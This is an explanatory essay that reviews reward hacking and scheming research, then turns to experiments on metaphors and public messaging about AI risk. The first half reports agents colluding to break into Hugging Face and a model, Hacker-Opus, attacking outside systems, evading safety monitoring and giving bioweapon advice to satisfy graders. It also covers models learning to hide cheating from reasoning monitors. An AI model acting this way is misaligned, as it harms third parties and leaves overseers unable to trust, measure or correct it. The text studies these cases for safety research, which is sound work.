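The best-known case comes from a boat-racing computer game called CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an AI system that they trained to play the game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training makes the better-scoring ones more frequent. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

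The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered the boat in a circle timed to hit them each time. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The system still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and a boat that follows the course hits 40 targets and finishes in two minutes, for 400 points. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every eight-second lap, so it earns 450 points in the same two minutes. Circling scores higher because points come only from hitting targets. The developers could add a bonus of 100 points for finishing, which would put racing ahead by 500 to 450. But if the game lasted four minutes and a boat stopped scoring at the finish line, the racing boat would still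 have 500 points and the circling boat would have 900.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2020), who collected cases of this kind, treat the boat's behaviour as a failure of reward shaping. Shaping means giving a system points on the way to a goal, so that it can start learning before it has reached the goal. Shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best if the points are "potential-based". In the simplest version, every position has a value, and the points for a move equal the change in value. For example, the boat could earn a point for each metre it moved towards the finish and lose a point for each metre away, so a full circle would earn nothing.

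That repair works for a race because a program can measure progress along a track. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether advice is good or whether software will still work next year, so developers use stand-ins such as users' ratings and automatic tests.

*Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, contains a general result about such stand-ins. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. If a system can choose among its options at random, in any proportions, two rewards that rank behaviours differently are unhackable only when one of them is constant. A constant reward gives every behaviour the same score, so a system can't learn anything from it. The result shows only what is possible, and a system may never find the flaw in its particular score during training. Useful unhackable pairs also exist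 when the system has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from.

### How often do systems cheat?

The boat is one of many early cases. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, retells several others from the DeepMind collection. One system had to grab a ball with a digital claw, and a human judged whether it had succeeded. It learned to fool the judge by hovering the claw in front of the ball. Another had to make a virtual body walk, but exploited a fault in the simulator to slide along instead. Rogero also describes a medical system that was supposed to recognize pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

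These cases show that very different kinds of system can game their goals. But people compiled the list by looking for failures, so it doesn't show how often systems fail. Barnett's complaint about people who choose frightening animals also applies to a list of frightening machines. He suggested counting every relevant case, which is much easier to do for software.

In a 2025 test that Rogero reproduces, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that models cheated in 80 per cent of attempts under the original instructions. The rate was 70 per cent when the instructions said not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when they asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The differences may be noise, but asking the models not to cheat did not come close to stopping them.

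Cheating also makes it hard to find out what a model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the "time horizon", the measure METR is best known for. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out how long a task the model can complete half the time.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted a model as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task ruled out. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR got three very different results, depending on how it treated these attempts:

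| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Other test results and the long-term trend led it to believe that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. But developers may not always have such evidence, and tests like these help them decide whether a model is safe to release.

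METR found the open cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could notice and report misbehaviour this obvious, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This looks like the kind of unfalsifiable claim that AgentMa complained about, but METR also said that deep access to the developer's internal systems would help to tell an honest model from one that is careful not to get caught. Tests before release don't provide that access. OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve METR's post, although METR said their review had not changed its conclusions.

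### The attack on Hugging Face

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Cotra is the researcher whose baby chimpanzee analogy Barnett objected to.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because of mistakes in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

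Like the boat, the agents gamed their goal, but with far more ability. The boat learned to circle by trial and error and harmed nothing outside a game, whereas the agents made plans, divided up the work and broke into a real company. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks. So they had not misunderstood the instructions, which supports Yudkowsky's point that understanding what people want is different from being motivated to do it.

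The three researchers who carried out the investigation spent only six days at OpenAI, covered mostly one week of activity, and relied on AI systems, which they described as often unreliable, to read most of the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the test had encouraged the agents to misbehave. The agents were instructed to hack and warned that they would fail if they used the wrong method, and by the report's estimate about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs were impossible to hack as intended.

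That objection means we can learn less from the attack about ordinary use, where fewer people set impossible tasks. The concern remains, though, because people do give AI systems impossible tasks by mistake, as OpenAI did here. Rogero also reports a study by the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for AI agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce rated nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe cases.

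### Does learning to cheat make a system worse in other ways?

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether AI systems that cheat on coding tests also misbehave in other ways. According to Rogero, the models that learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

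Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) followed this up on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model as large as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments from real training runs, choosing ones where they knew a model could cheat. They wanted to approximate what a developer would get without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus. In simulated tests, it attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

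Hacker-Opus seemed aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task. Sabotage of research did appear in the earlier study, so the kinds of misbehaviour that spread may depend on the details of training.

Another experiment, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), compared training runs in which models learned to cheat, or "reward hack", with runs in which they did not. Misalignment rose at about the time a model began to hack, and models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. The experiment also tested "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions present hacking as acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to hack, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to.

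This result is strange because the cheating was the same and only its description had changed. One explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to disregard what people want in general, which cheating with permission doesn't do because the model is still following instructions. But the researchers also trained a model on made-up documents to believe that hacking was compatible with good behaviour. It expressed the belief and defended it in debate, yet the misalignment still spread, as the paper's full title states. Rogero says that people don't understand well why inoculation works, and that the method has known gaps.

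### From a flawed score to a catastrophe

The argument from these cases to a catastrophe has several steps:

1. Developers train and test AI systems with scores that only approximate what they want.
2. Some systems learn to exploit the difference.
3. Such systems also do so outside training, and cause real harm for the sake of a score.
4. As systems become more capable, people find it harder to notice the exploits and correct them.
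5. A system far more capable than people could score best by taking resources or control away from them, and they could not stop it.

The cases give very strong support to the first two steps. They support the third step as a claim about what can happen, since the agents did attack Hugging Face. It is less clear how often this will happen, because Anthropic's researchers chose environments they knew to be flawed, and OpenAI's test was unusually frustrating.

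The evidence on the fourth step is mixed. Two of the studies Rogero reviews found that more capable models generally cheat more, though one found an exception in OpenAI's models and the other in Anthropic's. A third found that they cheat less. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated, which matters more for detection. Qi and colleagues write that Hacker-Opus's misalignment is very hard to detect with normal tests of behaviour. But people did discover the cases in this section, and OpenAI was able to pause its models afterwards.

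No case supports the fifth step directly. Hacker-Opus pursued the score on its current task, and a system like that has little reason to gain power it could use only after the task ended. The argument from instrumental convergence is much stronger for a system with a lasting goal. This difference might shrink as people give AI systems longer tasks. If a system had to run a business for a year and was scored on its profits, extra money and freedom from interference would be useful to it throughout that year. But developers would also have that year to notice what it was doing, so the conclusion depends on whether they could still check its work and stop it.

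Predicting a catastrophe from these cases therefore means extrapolating well beyond the data. The prediction is still easier to test than the conclusions people draw from apes or nuclear weapons. The argument for it would be much weaker if developers made systems far more capable and found, with good access to their internal workings, that the systems no longer exploited flawed scores.

### The chimpanzee that asked for an orange

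Some researchers doubt even the evidence about existing systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reviews research on "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compares this research to earlier attempts to teach language to apes.

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which excited people because she seemed to have combined two words to make a new meaning. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for him in the African jungle. But when Terrace documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing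 it. One "sentence" of 16 signs was just a string of requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, such as the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model.

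Summerfield and colleagues also think many studies lack proper comparisons. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it may only show that models follow instructions. Many studies also lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. For example, a model that must both finish a task and allow itself to be shut down might sometimes do one and sometimes the other. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way between recommending two desserts, though that sounds less sinister.

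Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing". They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without having a gangster's desires. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously, and they don't rule out that AI systems can scheme.

Their comparison with ape research is also an analogy, so the same four questions apply to it. It suggests that some claims about scheming will prove unfounded when somebody counts carefully. The ape research failed because of hopeful researchers, striking anecdotes and unnoticed cues, and all three can occur in AI research. For example, a prompt can steer a model as the trainers steered Nim. But better methods are easier to apply to AI, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence in its instructions, which nobody could do with a chimpanzee. The later experiments on reward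 hacking already compare models before and after training, or runs that learned to cheat with runs that didn't.

Summerfield and colleagues themselves note that Nim's signing was very similar to reward hacking. He had apparently learned that making signs for food, in almost any order, would bring the food sooner. This explanation disappointed people who hoped that apes could talk, but the same explanation doesn't make an AI system safe. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face were producing whatever would get them a passing score, as Nim did to get an orange, that is the fault developers need to worry about.

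Other replies accept much of the criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) presents a way to look for real incidents, partly because the experiments resemble real life too little and often don't test a hypothesis. It still concludes that research on scheming seems to have found worrying behaviour. *Position* (2026) asks for stronger evidence of humanlike misalignment and extends the criticism to research that looks inside a model, where different methods can give different explanations of what caused its behaviour.

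How much a missing comparison matters depends on the claim. A claim that a model is likely to blackmail people requires evidence of how often it does so in ordinary conditions. But one clear failure, even in a test designed to cause it, is enough to show that a model's safety training doesn't always hold. It is misleading to quote such a failure as evidence that the model is likely to fail in ordinary conditions.

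The complaint about language can also be answered, because it's hard to define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. And if a model is like an actor, its users still deal with the character it plays, so they have good reason to ask what that character is trying to do. But what they learn may not hold when the model plays other roles.

### Neither a funny bug nor a machine with malice

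Because the boat is funny, people may wrongly conclude that reward hacking is an ordinary software bug that engineers will find and fix. Engineers can often fix a particular exploit, though, and some of their general methods help. When Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that biased reasoning, one of the faults it associated with the incidents, had become less common in its newer models, and it thought changes in training were probably responsible.

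But the same assessment found no single root cause that engineers could remove, and Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Fixing one exploit can lead a system to another. Rogero describes how developers of the Chinese model Qwen blocked some of the commands that AI agents used to look up answers, and the agents then tried others. Developers can monitor the notes that a model writes while it reasons, which often reveal cheating. But if they penalize the model for cheating that appears in its notes, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it there. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

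When hundreds of agents secretly cooperated to attack a company, investigators traced the attack to the pursuit of a passing score, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the systems hate people. One of the investigators still called the attack a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A commenter on that post suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that hiding information had become a useful way to do it. At least one agent refused to take part because it recognized the activity as malicious.

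The mistake matters because someone who expects malice will look for hostility, and may feel safe when there is none. Hacker-Opus would probably have passed such a check. It attacked other people's computers when there was a score to gain, but otherwise seemed well-behaved.

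## Does a change of metaphor change people's opinions?

People who argue over whether to compare AI to apes or to nuclear weapons usually assume that the choice affects what an audience believes. Psychologists have tested this assumption with other topics, and some of their best-known experiments are about crime in a fictional city.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people how to deal with a literal wild beast or a literal virus in a city. Those who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading.

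Thibodeau and Boroditsky then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a city called Addison. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers. Enforcement meant measures such as more police and harsher sentences, and reform meant measures such as better schools and less poverty. Four more experiments, with people recruited online, varied the procedure:

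| Where the metaphor appeared | What people did | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In several phrases | Proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
| In one word at the start | Proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| Only in a vocabulary task before the report | Proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
| In one word at the start | Chose an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| In one word at the end | Chose an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

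Thinking of a synonym for "beast" before reading the report made no difference, so the word seems to have had an effect only when it described crime. The metaphor also had no reliable effect when it came after the facts. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next.

Hardly anyone named the metaphor when asked which part of the report had influenced them most. In the first experiment 3 per cent did, and most people pointed to the crime figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to mean that the metaphor influenced people without their noticing, but someone could notice its influence and still think the figures mattered more.

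### A dispute over neighbourhood watch

In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) let people choose from a list of policies and reported that the metaphor still influenced their choices. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) used the list in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. It added a group whose report called crime a "problem" rather than a beast or a virus. It also tested a version of the report without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", because these might have kept the metaphor in readers' minds.

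Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. Three of them had only about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the last had 1,026. In that experiment, each person's score was the number of enforcement policies, rather than reforms, among their top two. The average score was 1.05 for people who read the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version. In the two experiments that asked for people's views beforehand, participants favoured enforcement more after reading about Addison, whichever version they read.

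In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one of the five policies (developing neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach). Steen and colleagues had followed the original classification and counted it as enforcement, but when Thibodeau and Boroditsky surveyed a new sample in 2014, people rated it closer to reform.

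The result depended on how neighbourhood watch was classified. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the relevant answers from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with those from a new one of their own, 876 people in all. If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, 54 per cent of those who read "beast" chose enforcement, against 61 per cent of those who read "virus", the opposite of the predicted effect. If it counts as reform, 34.0 per cent of "beast" readers chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of "virus" readers, as predicted.

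Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified one policy after Steen and colleagues had reported no effect, so a further experiment that left out that policy is better evidence. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of people when crime was called a "beast" and 53.4 per cent when it was called a "virus". The difference was only just statistically significant.

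That gap of about 8 percentage points is less than half as large as the gaps in the first two experiments of 2011, though the task was different. Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote in 2011 that a single metaphor could shift opinion by more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans, but in the 2015 experiment that difference was 22 points. The metaphor probably affects what people say about crime, but by much less than the early results suggested.

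### The average of 91 studies

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political metaphor, with 34,783 participants in total. Each study compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11, which means the difference between the two groups' averages was 0.11 times the typical spread of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile.

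The effect was only 0.04 in studies that changed the metaphorical words in a message, and 0.22 in studies that changed what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts. For example, they count a news story about who is ahead in the polls as using a "game" metaphor, even if it contains no sporting words. But such a story also gives readers different information from a story about policy, so the metaphor may not be what changed their minds. Comparisons between AI and apes fall between the two types, because a speaker names the apes but usually adds a sentence or two of argument.

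Metaphors had a larger effect on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes such as support for a policy (0.10). Ten studies measured what people intended to do, and together showed no clear effect. An analogy might therefore change what someone believes about AI without making them much more likely to support a law or write to a politician.

The true average may be even smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects. This can happen when researchers publish small studies only if they find an effect. However, another test for missing studies suggested adding just one, which left the average at 0.11. Brugman and colleagues used only the first measurement when a study questioned people more than once, so their average doesn't measure how long the effects last.

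They left out the 2011 crime experiments because these had no version in plain language. Two metaphors that push opinions in opposite directions can leave readers further apart than either metaphor and plain language would.

AI could be an exception to these modest results. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) argues that metaphors are especially persuasive on complex subjects that people find unfamiliar and worrying, such as AI. But the paper classifies 49 kinds of metaphor and doesn't report an experiment. Brugman and colleagues found some evidence against the idea, since metaphorical concepts had about half as much effect for topics in science and education as for other topics.

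### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) also studied which comparisons the public already uses. The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, surveying about 1,000 different people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They matched the sample to the US population by gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. After removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors.

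A program grouped metaphors with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 categories. The most common were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent), followed by an assistant and a robot (8 per cent each). Genies, wizards and fortune tellers together made up 4 per cent, animals 2 per cent and thieves 0.5 per cent (57 people).

Cheng and colleagues asked people for the best metaphor for how AI works. Neither apes nor nuclear weapons had a category among the answers, and many of the animals were pets. People who mentioned a genie were mostly thinking of its apparently magical abilities, rather than wishes that go wrong or a genie that can't be put back in its bottle. This doesn't show that the public rejects the warnings, because the question wasn't about how dangerous AI might become. But a speaker who mentions a genie can't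 assume that listeners will think of the same part of the story.

During the survey, metaphors comparing AI to a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while those comparing it to a computer or search engine became less common. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent. Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model assigned a higher probability to "he" or "she" than to "it" as a replacement for "AI".

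A program also scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to lists of words such as "friendly" or "capable". Average warmth rose by 41 per cent and competence fell by 8 per cent. These scores are rough, since the program rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the scale runs from −1 to 1, so a small change can be a large percentage of an average near zero.

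### Does a metaphor create trust or express it?

Cheng and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI and whether they were willing to use it. Demographics, use of AI tools and the month of the survey accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor categories raised this by 3 percentage points, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it by another 6. The pattern was similar for willingness to use AI, with all these factors together accounting for 18 per cent of the variation. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less.

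None of this shows that someone who hears AI called a thief will start to distrust it. An illustrator who believes a company copied her drawings has a reason both to distrust AI and to call it a thief, and she would still have that reason if somebody told her AI was a teacher. Someone who gets good answers from a chatbot may call it a teacher because they already trust it. Everyone also answered the question about metaphors first, which may have affected their later answers about trust.

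Groups that mentioned genies more often did not consistently trust AI less, which makes a simple effect of the metaphor look less likely. Women and non-binary people mentioned genies more often than men did and trusted AI less. Non-white participants also mentioned genies more often than white participants did, but they trusted AI more. Younger participants were more likely than older ones to call AI a genie and less likely to call it a friend, and they trusted it less.

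Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish cause and effect. *Metaphors for AI*, Making Science Public's overview of recent research, nevertheless treats the results as evidence of how people can manipulate trust through metaphor. The survey can't show this, because the participants chose their own metaphors. An experiment would randomly assign each participant a metaphor to read, so people like the illustrator and the satisfied user would be spread roughly evenly across the groups.

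Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people reacted differently to a chatbot depending on whether its designers used a human or a non-human metaphor for it. But those reactions are weak evidence of whether an analogy would convince people that AI endangers humanity.

### How to compare apes, genies, bombs and real cases

The crime experiments and the survey don't show whether a speaker should choose apes, a genie, nuclear weapons or real cases of specification gaming. Making Science Public lists AI safety among the subjects that academic research on metaphor has neglected. A direct comparison would give different groups the same text with only the analogy changed. Testing whole messages against each other can show which one works better, but not whether the analogy was the reason.

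The shared text could explain in plain words that an AI system might pursue something its makers did not want, and that they might be unable to stop it. Four groups would also read a paragraph, each with a different analogy. A fifth would read a literal explanation of the same length, and a sixth would read about an unrelated subject. Comparing the fifth and sixth groups would show the effect of the argument alone, and comparing each of the first four with the fifth would show what its analogy added.

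Even a literal paragraph may not be a perfect control. Thibodeau and Boroditsky objected that "problem" is not only more literal than "beast" but also differs from it in vividness and emotional force. Having other people rate all the paragraphs for vividness beforehand could help researchers judge whether an analogy worked because of its reasoning or because it was exciting to read.

The example of the boat that circled a lagoon instead of finishing its race raises another difficulty, because it is a real case of AI behaviour as well as a comparison. If only one group read about it, that group would have more evidence than the others. The researchers could describe the boat to every group that reads the argument and tell only one of them that future systems may behave the same way.

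The researchers would need to measure more than concern, because the four analogies support different claims. They could ask separately whether people could stop a very capable AI system, whether it would do what its makers meant, and how many people a failure could harm. Comprehension questions would show whether readers had understood the text or had been frightened by something it did not say, for example that AI would hate them. The researchers should also decide in advance how to classify every policy they ask about, to avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch.

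Such an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group, or 7,800 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. Detecting a difference of only 0.04 between two analogies would take about 9,800 people in each of those two groups. A small experiment that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the analogies work equally well.

Finally, the researchers should question the same people again about a month later, without letting them reread the text. In the crime experiments, people answered within minutes of reading the report. After a month, someone might remember the gorillas but not the argument, or might have forgotten both and still feel worried about AI.

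## Which messages about AI danger move the general public?

A speaker has to decide which danger to talk about before choosing an analogy. A campaigner could warn, without any analogy, that AI will take people's jobs, harm their children or end humanity. Tests of which warning works best seem to contradict each other. Americans who had to choose between short messages liked the ones about extinction least, but a Harvard audience that spent an hour on the subject thought extinction more likely afterward.

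### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

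They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. A typical person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times and each theme about 10 times. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

A MaxDiff survey prevents people from giving every message top marks. When they rate messages one at a time on a five-point scale, many rate everything highly, and some are more generous than others.

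Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also scored well, with little difference between them. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest.

Weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and people over 65 with adult children were especially keen on the messages about children and jobs. The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

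The result for weapons doesn't show whether comparing AI to a nuclear bomb helps, because the survey varied the kind of harm, not the analogy. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that world events may also have raised the score for weapons.

Each theme had only three messages, so one message could change a theme's average a lot. The average for mental health was negative, but it would have been zero without one message that did very badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the way a message presents it, but three sentences about extinction by another writer might have scored better or worse than theirs.

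### What a forced choice leaves out

MaxDiff surveys ask people to pick the most and least compelling messages in a set. Campaigners can use the scores to choose between messages, but not to find out whether a low-scoring message changed anyone's mind. For example, one woman might be ready to write to her representative after reading any of four messages, while her neighbour finds all four ridiculous. Both still have to pick a best and a worst. If they rank the messages in the same order, their answers are identical, even though the messages moved only her.

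Extinction looks like a better subject for messages when polls ask about one danger at a time. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Roughly as many people worry about loss of control as about jobs, but more people pick the jobs messages when they have to choose.

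The message people choose in a survey may not lead them to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This casts some doubt on the claim that jobs are the best theme for mobilizing people. The survey can't settle the question, because respondents didn't have to sign a petition or contact anyone.

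Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The evidence for all three effects comes from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that they affect how people respond to messages about AI extinction.

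*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a counterexample because it did affect public opinion. The paper argues that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, it should become easier to warn people about AI once it has done something frightening in public.

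The people who ran this survey also work in advocacy and campaigning. They come from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank whose summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*, presents the paper as advice on mobilizing the public. They don't dismiss existential risk, and they hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes before the message test, and the same people then wrote the messages. The test would be better evidence if someone who believed in warning about extinction had written the three extinction messages.

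### What an argument does to people's estimates

AI Impacts tried to measure belief directly in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people, and asked how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and answered the original question again.

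In the first round, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate after reading an argument that AI is dangerous, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually attributed the drops to the counterarguments printed under each argument. Estimates rose overall in the two rounds without counterarguments.

People's answers didn't rise by much. In the largest round, 20 per cent of people raised their answer, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. Among 500 people, that is roughly 100 who raised it and 75 who lowered it. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time. The average rose from 24 per cent by about 1.3 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points.

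The way people entered their estimates also affected the results. Some typed a number, some dragged a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 per cent. People with sliders changed their answers far more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Two of the buttons covered "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent", which may have made small numbers seem more acceptable. An increase of 1.3 is therefore hard to trust, since the page layout could change the answers by more than that.

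One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. It was the third most compelling argument but the third worst at raising people's estimates. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that people can find an argument compelling without being persuaded by it. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. MaxDiff surveys rely on the word "compelling", so they may not show which arguments persuade people.

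The survey also included the argument that Ngo calls "second species", a fuller version of the gorilla problem. It raised estimates less than arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as "catastrophic tools" and "speed". The argument from expert opinion did worst, although people who warn about AI often use it. Respondents read that experts gave human extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". A commenter suggested that this number lowered people's estimates, because many had already given a higher one. That is plausible, and if it is right, speakers who cite worried experts would do better to leave out the figure.

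But with 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each one, too few to rank the arguments confidently. AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy" and did not carefully check it for errors. The finding about counterarguments also has a weakness, because it comes from comparing separate rounds of the survey rather than people randomly assigned to see counterarguments or not.

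### Frightening and hopeful articles

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran an experiment with a proper control group. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Besides the control group, each group read a different version of an article explaining that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused them or because they got out of control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version began with fear and ended with hope.

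The fearful article raised people's sense of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9 per cent of those who read the fearful article chose 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

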